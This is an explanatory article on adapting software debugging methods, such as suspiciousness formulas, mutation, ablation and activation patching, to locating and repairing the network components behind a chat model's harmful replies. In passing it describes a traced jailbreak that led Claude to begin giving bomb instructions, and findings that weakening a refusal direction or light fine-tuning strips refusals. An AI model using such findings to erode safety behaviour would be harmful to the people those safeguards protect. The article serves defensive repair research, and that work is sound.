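# Fault localization and regression testing for targeted fixes to unsafe model behaviour

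## Debugging software and repairing a trained model

Fault localization is the search for the part of a system responsible for a failure. Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. Programmers have done both for decades, and researchers have since applied them to neural networks. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to some kind of request. Its developers could retrain the whole model, but retraining is expensive and may change other behaviour unintentionally. They could instead try to find the parts of the network responsible for the harmful answers, change only those, and then test the model's other behaviour. This kind of change is a *targeted repair*, and the behaviour it aims to remove is the *target failure*.

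*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies ship safety fixes for large language models (LLMs, the networks behind chatbots) the way vendors ship software patches, as small add-ons between major releases. Repairing a model can follow the same order of work as debugging software, but the guarantees are weaker, for reasons that are easiest to see by comparison with an ordinary bug.

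### Fixing a software bug

Zeller's *How Failures Come to be* teaches debugging with a short sorting program. Given 9 8 7, the program correctly prints 7 8 9, but given 11 14, it prints 0 11. The program passes its sorting routine an item count that wrongly includes the program's own name, so the routine sorts one memory cell too many. In the failing run, that extra cell happened to hold a zero, which was sorted to the front and pushed the 14 out of the output. Passing a count one lower fixes the bug.

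Zeller calls the wrong argument the *defect*, meaning the error in the code. The list with a stray zero in it is an *infected state*, and the wrong printout is the *failure*, the only part a user sees. Debugging means working back from the failure through the infected state to the defect. A defect can also do no visible harm, as with the input 9 8 7.

The programmer first makes the failure repeatable by turning the bad run into a test, which requires the program to print 11 14 when given 11 14. The test fails until the bug is fixed. The programmer then locates the defect. Zeller prints the variables when sorting begins and finds three items already in the list instead of two, which rules out the sorting routine and points to the line that called it.

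With more tests there is a cruder way, which needs no insight into the program. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VoxelSBFL*, a paper on robot failures, illustrate it with a program that calculates a fee, where one line multiplies by 0.20 instead of 0.10. Two of its five tests fail. Both failing tests run the bad line and none of the three passing tests does, so that line goes to the top of the list of suspects. (Various formulas turn such counts into a *suspiciousness score* for each line.)

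The programmer then patches the code, which is easy to do badly. Zeller's *Fixing the Defect* gives two examples of bad patches. One adds a special case that returns the right answer when the input is 17. The other, which Zeller calls "ignorant surgery", makes the sorting loop stop one item early. The 11 14 test then passes, but the routine goes wrong for any other code that gives it the correct count. Zeller advises waiting to change the code until one has a theory of how the failure came about that explains why the change will stop it.

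The last step is to rerun the tests. Benchmarks that test AI models on fixing real bugs have standard names for the tests involved. As *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) defines them, *fail-to-pass* tests fail before the patch and pass after it, which is evidence that the patch worked. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times, which is evidence that the patch broke nothing unrelated that those tests cover. A *regression suite* is a fixed set of tests that developers keep and rerun after every change. A *collateral regression* is anything that was acceptable before the patch and is worse after it.

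### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. The list for a given token, as it changes from layer to layer, is that token's *residual stream*. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

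state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

The attention block consists of parallel *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a mix of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance, to the current token's stream. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time, and its units are *neurons*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers on finding and adjusting such parts, defines a neuron by two sets of numbers. The incoming set determines which pattern the neuron responds to, and the outgoing set determines what it adds to the stream when that pattern appears. All such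 stored numbers are called *weights*. Training sets them, and they don't change while the model is in use. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular prompt.

Each attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total, so the model's final scores for the next token are a sum with one term for each head and each block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). We can therefore measure how much a single head contributed to an abusive word's score. This measures only the head's direct contribution, since the head also changes what every later layer receives.

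A component can also be a *direction* rather than a physical part. A token's residual stream is a point in a space with very many dimensions, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes that space as organised around directions that correspond to meaningful features. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), a study of repairs to unsafe models, describes earlier work that found a well-known example, a direction associated with refusing. Weakening it makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it can make the model refuse harmless ones. The usual argument for working with directions, which Zhang and colleagues repeat, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

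A developer can therefore retrain one layer and freeze the others, switch off an attention head or a neuron, or overwrite chosen weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged and add a vector to the activations each time the model runs.

### Where the analogy strains

A person typed the wrong argument into the sorting program, but nobody types in a model's weights. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, write that an ordinary program expresses its logic in control flow, the order of its branches and loops, while a network's logic lies in its weights and activation functions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) said that the company did not understand how its models do most of what they do. The small part its researchers had traced did not resemble code with a separate line for each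 job. To add 36 and 59, the company's model Claude uses one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combines the results.

The same researchers also traced a *jailbreak*, a prompt built to get round a model's safety training. The prompt led Claude to spell out "bomb" from the first letters of other words and then begin giving instructions. Claude kept going partly because of the mechanisms that make it finish a grammatical, coherent sentence, and it refused only after the sentence ended. A failure can therefore depend on a component that no developer would want to remove, because it is useful everywhere else.

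A bug in a real program may not sit in a single wrong line, and *A Fault Localization and Debugging Support Framework driven by Bug Tracking Data* (2021) reports criticism of localization research for assuming that it does. A bug can also have more than one correct fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) deals with benchmark tests that programmers wrote to confirm one particular fix and that can reject other equally good fixes.

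A trained model can be fixed in far more ways than ordinary software. Arif and colleagues reduce toxic output by placing a learned prefix of 50 artificial tokens before the user's input. In Llama-2-7B, the prefix adds 0.003% more parameters and changes no existing weights. It improves safety about as much as LoRA, a common method that trains small extra matrices inside the model's layers and needed about 200 times as many parameters in this case.

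That result weakens a line of reasoning that works well for programmers. Zeller accepts a successful correction as confirmation of the diagnosis, because if the failure has gone, the defect must have caused it. But a prefix at the input can make abuse disappear wherever in the network it arose. If a change at layer 20 removes a failure, that shows layer 20 can influence the failure, but it is rather weak evidence that the failure started there.

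Tests are also less reliable for language models. A model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can bring a polite reply on one run and an insult on the next. Developers can suppress the draw by setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero, but *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) notes that outputs from commercial models can still differ between runs. Updates also change results. Ma and colleagues had versions of GPT-3.5 from 2022 and 2023 classify comments as toxic or harmless, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong when one version replaced another. Those models are long obsolete, but *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that a single failing test reliably signals a fault in ordinary software but not in a system built on a language model. Both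 papers recommend judging by sets of related tests.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. The sorting program's output of 0 11 is clearly wrong, but deciding whether a reply is abusive or merely blunt takes judgement. The rule, classifier or person that makes this judgement is called the *grader*. Canesse and colleagues used a classifier called WildGuard, which reached 92.6% accuracy when they checked it against human evaluation. They then reviewed the leading candidates by hand and discarded the borderline ones, because it is hard to tell whether a patch has removed anything when the answer is borderline.

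### An abusive chat model

Suppose a chat model often writes abuse when a user asks for a message putting down a named colleague, though its developers want it to decline. The developers run 100 prompts at temperature zero and pass the replies to a grader. Twenty prompts produce abuse. These *failing* prompts are the record of the target failure. The other 80 are *passing* prompts. Some are put-down requests that the model already declines, some ask for help with a colleague's farewell speech or a complaint to a manager, and the rest have nothing to do with colleagues.

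The 20 correspond loosely to the failing test in the sorting program, and the 80 to the old tests. If the grader is about as accurate as WildGuard, about seven of the hundred labels are wrong, which is a lot when only twenty mark failures.

### What a reliable fix must do

A fix for this model must first remove the target failure, so that the 20 prompts stop producing abuse on repeated runs, not just on one. The model must show the failure before the fix, because there is nothing to repair if it already refuses the prompt. Canesse and colleagues put 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections to eight open models, and their classifier marked only 6,380 of the 122,512 answers, about 5%, as unsafe answers to the request.

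The fix must also hold on *harmful variants*, which are altered versions of the prompt that keep its harmful intent. Without this check, a developer could miss that the fix works only on the original prompt, like the special case for 17. For each failure, Canesse and colleagues generate 19 variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven copies with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. If the chat model declines to insult a colleague in English but does so in French, the fault is still there.

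A patch that makes the model refuse any prompt mentioning a colleague is the counterpart of ignorant surgery. A reliable fix must leave the model willing to answer *benign neighbours*, harmless prompts that share wording or structure with the target failure, such as the farewell speech. Canesse and colleagues generate ten for each failure. Five keep the structure of the harmful request but give it a harmless purpose, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless context. The fix must also preserve general ability, which researchers often measure with a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU. Both checks are necessary, because Canesse and colleagues found that MMLU scores can stay almost level while a patched model refuses many of the benign neighbours.

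Lastly, the fix has to survive later changes to the model. A patched program normally stays patched until somebody edits the code again, but developers routinely *fine-tune* a finished model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), which can shift weights throughout the network. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can undo much of a model's refusal behaviour, though a few safety examples can restore it.

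Deliberate edits wear off in a similar way. For *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues changed facts stored in several models, then fine-tuned the models on other material to see whether the changes lasted. The edits generally decayed across 254 configurations. In one case, with 1,000 edits to Llama 2, the success rate fell from 93% to 50%. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer. These were factual edits on small and fairly old models, so the rates are weak evidence about safety repairs in current ones. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a repair will last just because nobody retrains the repaired layer. The developers of the abusive chat model would have to rerun their prompts, variants and neighbours after every later round of training, even if it had nothing to do with abuse.

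## Ranking suspect components from passing and failing prompts

Ranking the fee program's lines by which tests ran them was a small example of *spectrum-based fault localization*, where the *spectrum* is the record of which lines each test executes. Developers rarely have a theory of what causes a bug in a neural network, so a method that doesn't need one is attractive.

For the abusive chat model, the tests are the 100 prompts, 20 failing and 80 passing. Unlike a line of code, a neuron doesn't simply run or not run, so for now we count it as active when its activation exceeds some threshold.

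### Three formulas for suspiciousness

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied three scoring formulas from software testing to neural networks. Let F and P be the total numbers of failing and passing prompts, and let f and p be the numbers of each on which a given component is active.

Tarantula = (f/F) ÷ (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f ÷ √(F × (f + p))

D* = f³ ÷ (p + F − f)

Tarantula compares how often a component is active on failing prompts with how often it is active on passing ones. It gives 1 to a component that is active only on failing prompts, and 0.5 to one that is active at the same rate in both groups. Ochiai gives 1 only to a component that is active on every failing prompt and no passing prompt, so each failing prompt on which the component is inactive lowers the score. D* raises the number of failing prompts with the component active to an adjustable power, which Eniser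 and colleagues set to 3. It then divides the result by the number of passing prompts with the component active plus the number of failing prompts with it inactive. D* has no upper limit, so its values are useful only for ranking components.

For example, a neuron that is active on 18 of the 20 failing prompts and 12 of the 80 passing ones has rates of 0.90 and 0.15. Tarantula therefore gives it a score of 0.90 ÷ 1.05, or 0.86, and Ochiai gives it 18 ÷ √(20 × 30), or 0.73. The table compares this "selective" neuron with one that is active on every prompt, as a neuron that helps with grammar might be, and one that is active on only two prompts, both failing.

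| Neuron | Active on failing prompts | Active on passing prompts | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 18 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 417 |
| Always active | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 100 |
| Rare | 2 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

All three formulas rank the selective neuron above the one that is always active, but they disagree about the rare neuron. Tarantula ranks it first because it is active on two failing prompts and no passing ones. If the grader mislabelled both prompts, its score would drop from 1.00 to zero. Ochiai and D* rank it last because it is inactive on the other 18 failing prompts. In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will be active on only two failing prompts by chance, so Tarantula looks risky when the failing set is this small.

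### From executed lines to active neurons

A line of code either runs or doesn't, but every neuron in an ordinary network computes an output for every input, so applying the method to networks requires a threshold for counting a neuron as active. This threshold is the weak point, and Hashemifar and colleagues criticise DeepFault for needing an arbitrary one. If the threshold is very low, most neurons look like the always-active one in the table, and if it is very high, they look like the rarely active one.

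Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault on six image classifiers, all tiny by current standards. Three classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and have between 18,680 and 27,420 parameters. The other three sort small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and the largest has 1.25 million parameters. The researchers counted activity in the hidden layers separately for each class of image. They then selected the highest-scoring neurons as a group, because a network's output depends on many neurons and identifying just one would explain little.

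Nobody knew which neurons in these networks were faulty, or whether any were, so the researchers could not check the suspicious neurons against known faults. Instead, they took images that a network classified correctly, changed the pixels slightly to raise the activation of the suspicious neurons, and measured how often the network still classified the images correctly. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers in a similar way.

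On one digit network, with ten neurons selected, accuracy on the altered images was 13% with each of the three formulas and 87% with random neurons. On the smallest photograph network, also with ten neurons, it was 20% with Tarantula, 16% with Ochiai and 79% with random neurons. D* did no better than random there, leaving accuracy at 90%, and its results across the three photograph networks did not differ significantly from random selection. On the photograph network whose layers the researchers examined, D* had mostly picked neurons in early layers, unlike Tarantula. The researchers concluded that no formula is best everywhere, which matches experience with ordinary software.

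These experiments show that the formulas find neurons that strongly influence the network's decisions. Eniser and colleagues infer that these neurons' weights are badly trained, which doesn't follow. A large change in any influential neuron's activation may change the answer, whether or not its weights are at fault. Retraining the suspicious neurons, or planting a fault and checking whether the formulas found it, would have tested the inference more directly.

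### Following relevance from layer to layer

DeepFault scores each neuron separately. Hashemifar and colleagues object that errors spread from layer to layer, so one neuron's fault can affect a whole pathway. A neuron can also be strongly active yet contribute almost nothing to the decision, because later layers give it little weight. Their method, NP-SBFL, therefore identifies which neurons mattered for each decision before scoring them on passing and failing tests.

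It does this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted class and distributes it backwards through the network. The technique divides each neuron's share, called its *relevance*, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed (the feeding neuron's output times the connecting weight). For example, if a neuron has 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer. In each layer, the method then keeps the smallest set of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the total. It scores these neurons and links the most suspicious ones in successive layers into a path.

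The researchers used Tarantula, Ochiai and a formula called Barinel, which is the share of a component's active cases that fail, f ÷ (f + p). When every component faces the same tests, Barinel ranks them in the same order as Tarantula, so it adds little. They evaluated the results as DeepFault did, by altering images to activate the suspicious neurons. NP-SBFL with Tarantula reached a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai.

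That comparison changes two things at once, because Hashemifar and colleagues also introduced a new way of altering the images, which activates the path one layer at a time. When they combined the path-based ranking with ordinary, single-stage alteration, the detection rate was only 60.61%, well below DeepFault's. Much of the gain seems to come from better image alteration, so it is weak evidence that following paths locates faults better. Weighing a neuron's activity by its effect on the output is still a sensible idea, and the gradient scores for language models also use it.

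### Activation contrasts in language models

A neuron in a language model has an activation at every token, so one prompt produces many values per neuron. Researchers average them, take the largest, or use the value at a single token. *MINER* (2024), a study of multimodal models, uses the largest because a neuron that is often weakly active may contribute less than one with a few strong activations.

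Most of this work drops the threshold and compares averages. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, subtract each neuron's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean on harmful ones. They keep the neuron if this difference is more than two standard deviations above the layer's average. *SEAL* (2026) applies nearly the same rule to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. It ignores the sign of the difference, so it also selects neurons that are less active on harmful prompts.

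A single extreme activation can distort a difference in means. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 20 on one harmful prompt and zero on 19 others, while another stays close to 1 on all 20. Both average 1. If both also average zero on 20 harmless prompts, their differences in means are identical, but only the steady neuron reliably separates the two groups. Liang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the typical spread of the values, and set the cut-off at 1. The erratic neuron gets a d of about 0.3, while the steady one gets 5 if its values have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. But the researchers accept a neuron that passes *either* test, so an erratic neuron with a large enough mean difference is still selected.

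Contrasting activations between two sets of prompts takes little compute. An ordinary run of the model yields the activations of all its components, so 100 prompts need 100 runs however many neurons there are. However, comparing harmful with harmless prompts is different from comparing failing with passing ones. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the set, the neurons that stand out may be the ones involved in refusing.

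Some researchers do compare failures with successes. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) ranks neurons by how their activation differs between a model's correct and incorrect answers. It first discards the three quarters of neurons that are least often active, which would probably remove the rarely active neuron in the table. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) compares failed and correct tool use, where a model calls an outside program. This comparison is the closest to what the developers of the abusive chat model need.

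Another approach keeps the prompts the same and changes the model. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) looks for "safety neurons" by comparing a model that has had safety training with an earlier version that has not, which measures what the training changed. This requires both versions and about twice as many runs. It is also better suited to finding what makes a model refuse than what makes it abusive. If safety training never covered requests to put down a colleague, the two versions may behave alike on them, and the comparison will reveal little.

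Activation alone also doesn't measure how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, because that depends on its outgoing weights too. A neuron with an activation of 5 and outgoing weights of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.5, while one with an activation of 1 and weights of length 2 adds a vector four times as long. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) therefore multiplies activation by weight length, on the argument that activation shows only how strongly a neuron responds and weight length shows only how much influence it could have. *SafeNexus* (2026) and *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* use similar products. The product is an improvement on activation alone and takes almost no extra computation, but it doesn't measure the vector's direction, so two neurons can score the same even if one pushes the model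 towards refusal and the other pushes it away.

### Probes

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a component's outputs. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) ran a model on harmful and harmless instructions and trained one probe on the outputs of each attention head. It marked the heads whose probes were most accurate on separate examples as safety-critical. The model stays frozen, so the method needs one run per prompt, a set of labels and a small training job for each head.

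The separate examples are essential because an attention head in Llama-2-7B outputs 128 numbers per token, and a linear classifier with more inputs than training prompts can nearly always fit its labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Raw accuracy can also mislead. In the running example, a probe that always predicts "pass" is right on 80% of the prompts.

A probe measures whether the label is readable from a component's output. Zhang and colleagues stress that this doesn't show whether the model uses that information, and they rate probing as weak evidence of cause. For example, a head may carry a readable signal that no later layer uses.

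### Input-times-gradient

Gradient scores come closer to measuring how responsible a neuron is for an output. The *gradient* of an output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the output would change if the neuron were switched off. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 3 and each extra unit of activation adds 0.4 to the model's score for an abusive word, switching the neuron off should lower the score by about 1.2.

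This estimate is fast to compute because one forward and one backward pass through the model give it for every neuron. Switching neurons off one at a time would instead take a run for each of the roughly 350,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B's feed-forward blocks.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, use this score to repair models that write code. For them, a failure is a wrong next token. They take a high activation as a sign that the neuron was critical in causing the failure, and a high gradient as a sign that changing the neuron would help to solve it. A neuron that scores highly on the product is a "buggy neuron". (Two other repair tools, Arachne and IRepair, also use gradients to decide where to act.)

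They warn against comparing gradient scores from different layers. The normalisation and non-linear steps between layers make gradients numerically unstable, so a neuron in one layer can outscore a neuron in another for reasons unrelated to the failure. They instead choose the layer first, by disabling each layer in turn and measuring how much the model's error changes, and then rank the neurons inside it. Comparing activation scores across layers may need similar care. *SafeNexus* ranks neurons within each layer, while *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* ranks neurons from all layers in one list.

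The estimate also assumes that a neuron's effect changes linearly as its activation falls to zero. Where the effect has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even though removing the neuron would make a large difference. A variant called integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over several steps between a baseline and the actual value, but it needs a backward pass for each step.

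Choosing which output to measure is a harder problem for safety work. Code generation often has a single correct token, but an abusive message can take thousands of forms, so the developers would have to settle on a target such as the first insulting word. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* prefers activation-based scores partly because they need no target response. But a score with no target isn't tied to the failure the developers want to fix, so an imperfect target seems better than none for a targeted repair.

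### Why activation size misleads inside attention

The size of a neuron's activation in a feed-forward block has a fairly clear meaning because the neuron's outgoing weights are fixed, so doubling the activation doubles what the neuron adds to the residual stream. This reasoning doesn't hold for activations inside an attention head.

A head uses a list of numbers called a *query* for the current token and another called a *key* for each token it can look at. It multiplies the query with each key to get relevance scores, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The effect of a large number in the query depends on the number in the same position in each key. If all the keys hold the same value there, the large number changes every token's relevance score by the same amount and leaves the proportions unchanged, but a ranking by activation size would still place it near the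 top.

For this reason *MINER* uses activation size only for feed-forward neurons and scores the units that compute queries and keys by the attention they receive or give. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) does not use activation size. It compares 51 pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb and the same request with "model" in place of "bomb". One score measures how much more strongly a head attends, from the end of the prompt, to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. The paper calls high-scoring heads *harmful detection heads*.

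The researchers' other score measures how far each head's output points in a direction associated with refusing. To find this direction, they average the residual stream while the model answers the harmful prompts, usually with a refusal, and subtract the average for its answers to the harmless ones. The heads with the highest scores are *refusal heads*. The score distinguishes a head that pushes towards refusal from one whose output is just as large but points in an unrelated direction.

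### Association and cause

A high score on any of these measures shows that a component's activity, or the information in it, correlates with the failure. It does not establish that the component produces the harmful answer. Even a gradient score only estimates an effect.

The selective neuron, with its Tarantula score of 0.86, might help to write abuse, or it might just respond to the topic of putting down a colleague, whatever the model goes on to say. Suppose that 12 of the 80 passing prompts are put-down requests that the model declines, and that the neuron is active on those 12 and no other passing prompts. If the developers set aside the 68 unrelated prompts, the neuron is active on 18 of 20 failing prompts and 12 of 12 passing ones, and its Tarantula score falls to 0.47, below the always-active neuron's 0.50. Its Ochiai score stays at 0.73, because that formula does not use the number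 of passing prompts on which the neuron is inactive. But the always-active neuron's Ochiai score rises from 0.45 to 0.79, so it now ranks higher on both measures.

The neuron looked suspicious mainly because most of the passing prompts were about something else. Developers can get a better ranking by including many harmful requests that the model already handles properly. Contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts don't compare these requests with the harmful ones the model mishandles, so they are especially likely to pick up components that detect a topic.

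Removing such a component could make the model less safe. Chu and colleagues studied six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found detection heads mainly in the early and middle layers, and refusal heads in later ones. They copied the detection heads' output from the run on a harmless prompt into the run on its harmful counterpart, changing nothing else. In five of the six models, this closed between 19.5% and 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution to refusing. In Llama 3 it closed only 0.7%. So in most of these models, the heads that react most visibly to harmful words help cause the refusal, and a developer could mistake one for the source of the abuse.

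Refusal heads can mislead in the same way. A refusal head may be active on a failing prompt because it promotes declining, but too weakly to prevent the abusive reply, and an activation contrast doesn't distinguish it from a head that promotes abuse. A gradient score can help if the developer keeps its sign. When computed on an abusive word, the gradient score is positive for components that raise the model's score for that word and negative for those that lower it. The formula in Gu and colleagues discards the sign because it takes the length of the resulting vector.

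Components that contribute to the answer can play different roles. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes neurons that hold information about the predicted word from neurons that activate them, which may hold no such information themselves. A score based on each neuron's direct contribution to the final word will find the first kind but can miss the second. The paper therefore scores the activating neurons separately, by how well their output matches the pattern that a neuron holding the information responds to.

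Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, argue that hand-designed safety scores are unreliable and pick out disconnected heads and neurons instead of a complete working circuit. Their method learns which components to select. It gives every component an on-off switch and trains all the switches together to find a small set of components whose removal takes away the safety behaviour but leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged. This requires a training run, but the search takes into account the effect of switching components off, which a ranking leaves to be tested afterwards.

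## Testing suspects by altering them

The direct way to test whether a suspicious component produces the abuse is to alter it and rerun the prompts. Software engineers base a family of localization methods on this idea. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, run much the same experiments under other names.

### Mutation in ordinary programs

A spectrum-based method records whether a line ran. *Mutation-based fault localization* tests whether the line affects the result, as *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) puts it. A tool makes a small change to one line, such as turning a < b into a > b, and reruns all the tests on the altered program, the *mutant*. It repeats this with many small changes, then scores each line by which tests its mutants disturbed. (Programmers also use mutants to grade a test suite, by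 counting how many the tests notice.)

The two best-known versions, MUSE and Metallaxis, differ in what counts as a disturbance. MUSE counts only tests that switch between passing and failing. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) gives the reasoning: changing a line that is already wrong is unlikely to make more tests fail and may even fix some, while changing a healthy line tends to break tests that used to pass. MUSE computes the following for each mutant and averages it over all the mutants of a line, with α as a constant that balances the two shares:

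share of failing tests that now pass − α × share of passing tests that now fail

Metallaxis counts any change in a test's output, even from one wrong answer to another. It treats the bug itself as a kind of mutant, so other mutants of the same line should change the output of the same tests. It scores each mutant with a formula such as Ochiai, replacing "the component is active" with "the mutant changes this test's output", and gives each line the score of its most suspicious mutant.

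*Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon, 2016) illustrates the difference with a function that should return the median of three integers. One line uses y where it should use x. Given 3, 1, 5, the function returns 1 instead of 3, while five other tests pass. Adding 1 to y on the faulty line changes the wrong answer from 1 to 2 and breaks one passing test. Metallaxis gives the line 1 ÷ √(1 × 2), or 0.71, the highest score in the program. MUSE misses the line because 2 is also wrong, so the failing test still fails. On 30 real bugs in standard Unix tools, a programmer following Metallaxis would read 18% of the statements to reach the bug, compared with 37% for MUSE.

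The function's last line, which returns the answer, is correct, but every answer passes through it. Adding 1 there changes all six results, and Metallaxis ranks the line second. Adding 2 would have made the failing test pass, because the wrong answer of 1 would have become 3. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FLIMs*, call such mutants *interference mutants*. They argue that if a change to a correct line affects a failing test, the line must lie on a path by which the error reaches the output. They trained language models to recognise these mutants and discount them. This ranked the fault first in 96 of 395 faulty Java programs, about a quarter, compared with an average of 52 for existing methods.

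### Mutating a trained network

*Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) adapts both versions in a tool called deepmufl. The tool treats inputs the network gets right as passing tests and inputs it gets wrong as failing tests. Its 79 kinds of mutation include adding 1 to a neuron's weights, halving them, replacing a layer's activation function (which turns each neuron's weighted sum into its output), and deleting a layer. The tool applies these mutations to the trained network without retraining it, then ranks the layers.

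In the paper's worked example, a two-layer network predicts whether three lengths form a triangle and gets four of six test cases wrong. Mutating the first layer affects only the two cases the network had right, so that layer scores 0. Replacing the second layer's activation function, which was the actual mistake, affects three of the four cases the network had wrong and neither of the two it had right, so the second layer scores 1.

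The researchers tested deepmufl on 109 faulty networks taken from questions on the programming site StackOverflow. The answers identified the real mistakes, so the researchers could check the rankings against known faults, which Eniser and colleagues could not do for DeepFault. With the MUSE formula, deepmufl ranked a faulty layer first in 53 cases. The best of four other tools found 30 of the bugs, and deepmufl found 21 that all four missed. The best version of Metallaxis ranked a faulty layer first in 47 cases, fewer than MUSE, whereas Titcheu Chekam and colleagues found that Metallaxis did better than MUSE in ordinary programs.

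These results are weak evidence about unsafe chat models. In 80 of the 109 networks, the bug was a wrong activation function, which is a design mistake. Both faulty networks printed in the paper have only two layers, so a random guess at the faulty layer would be right half the time. Deepmufl also cannot find faults in the training data, because it examines only the finished network. If a chat model is abusive, the cause is probably what it learned rather than its design.

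The other obstacle is computing time. Testing all the mutants of one of these small networks took about 17 minutes on average. Testing a random half of them halved the time and still found 49 of the 53 bugs. Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, grouped similar mutants and tested one from each group. On eight image classifiers with fewer than 500,000 parameters each, this sped up the work by 35% with little loss of accuracy. Savings of that size don't help much with a language model. Mutating each of the 350,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7B once, and running each mutant on 100 prompts, would require generating and grading 35 million replies. Developers of a large model would do better to rank the components first with a faster method and alter only the top suspects.

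### Switching a component off

One of the three mutations in Lyons and Ghanbari sets a neuron's weights and bias to zero, so the neuron no longer affects the answer. Interpretability researchers call this kind of test *ablation*, though they usually overwrite a component's activations during a run and leave its weights unchanged.

Suppose the developers of the abusive chat model ablate one attention head. Twelve of the 20 failing prompts stop producing abuse, and four of the 80 passing prompts start producing it. With α set to 1, the MUSE formula gives 0.60 − 0.05, or 0.55. Ablating a refusal head might instead fix none of the failing prompts and make 12 of the passing ones produce abuse, for a score of −0.15. An activation contrast could rank both heads near the top, but ablation distinguishes them. The developers should still read the replies, because if ablating a head makes the model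 produce gibberish, a grader that checks only for abuse will pass all 20 prompts.

*Zero ablation* replaces the component's output with zeros to test whether the behaviour depends on that output at all. Its weakness is that zero isn't a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary for the model. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, setting it to zero moves it much further than any prompt does, and later layers may depend on its value staying near 5.

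*Mean ablation* would set this neuron to 5, its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the part of the output that varies, so it tests whether the behaviour depends on how the component responds to a particular prompt. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zero and mean ablation while cutting a model down to the components one task needs. With zero ablation, the smaller model had to keep more components to perform well, because zeroing even an irrelevant one could disrupt later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that harms the model least, so any remaining damage is not due to a poor choice of constant.

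### Copying activations between prompts

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activations with those from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones and measures how far the model's scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry the difference between the two landmarks. Patching components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as the English language, has no effect.

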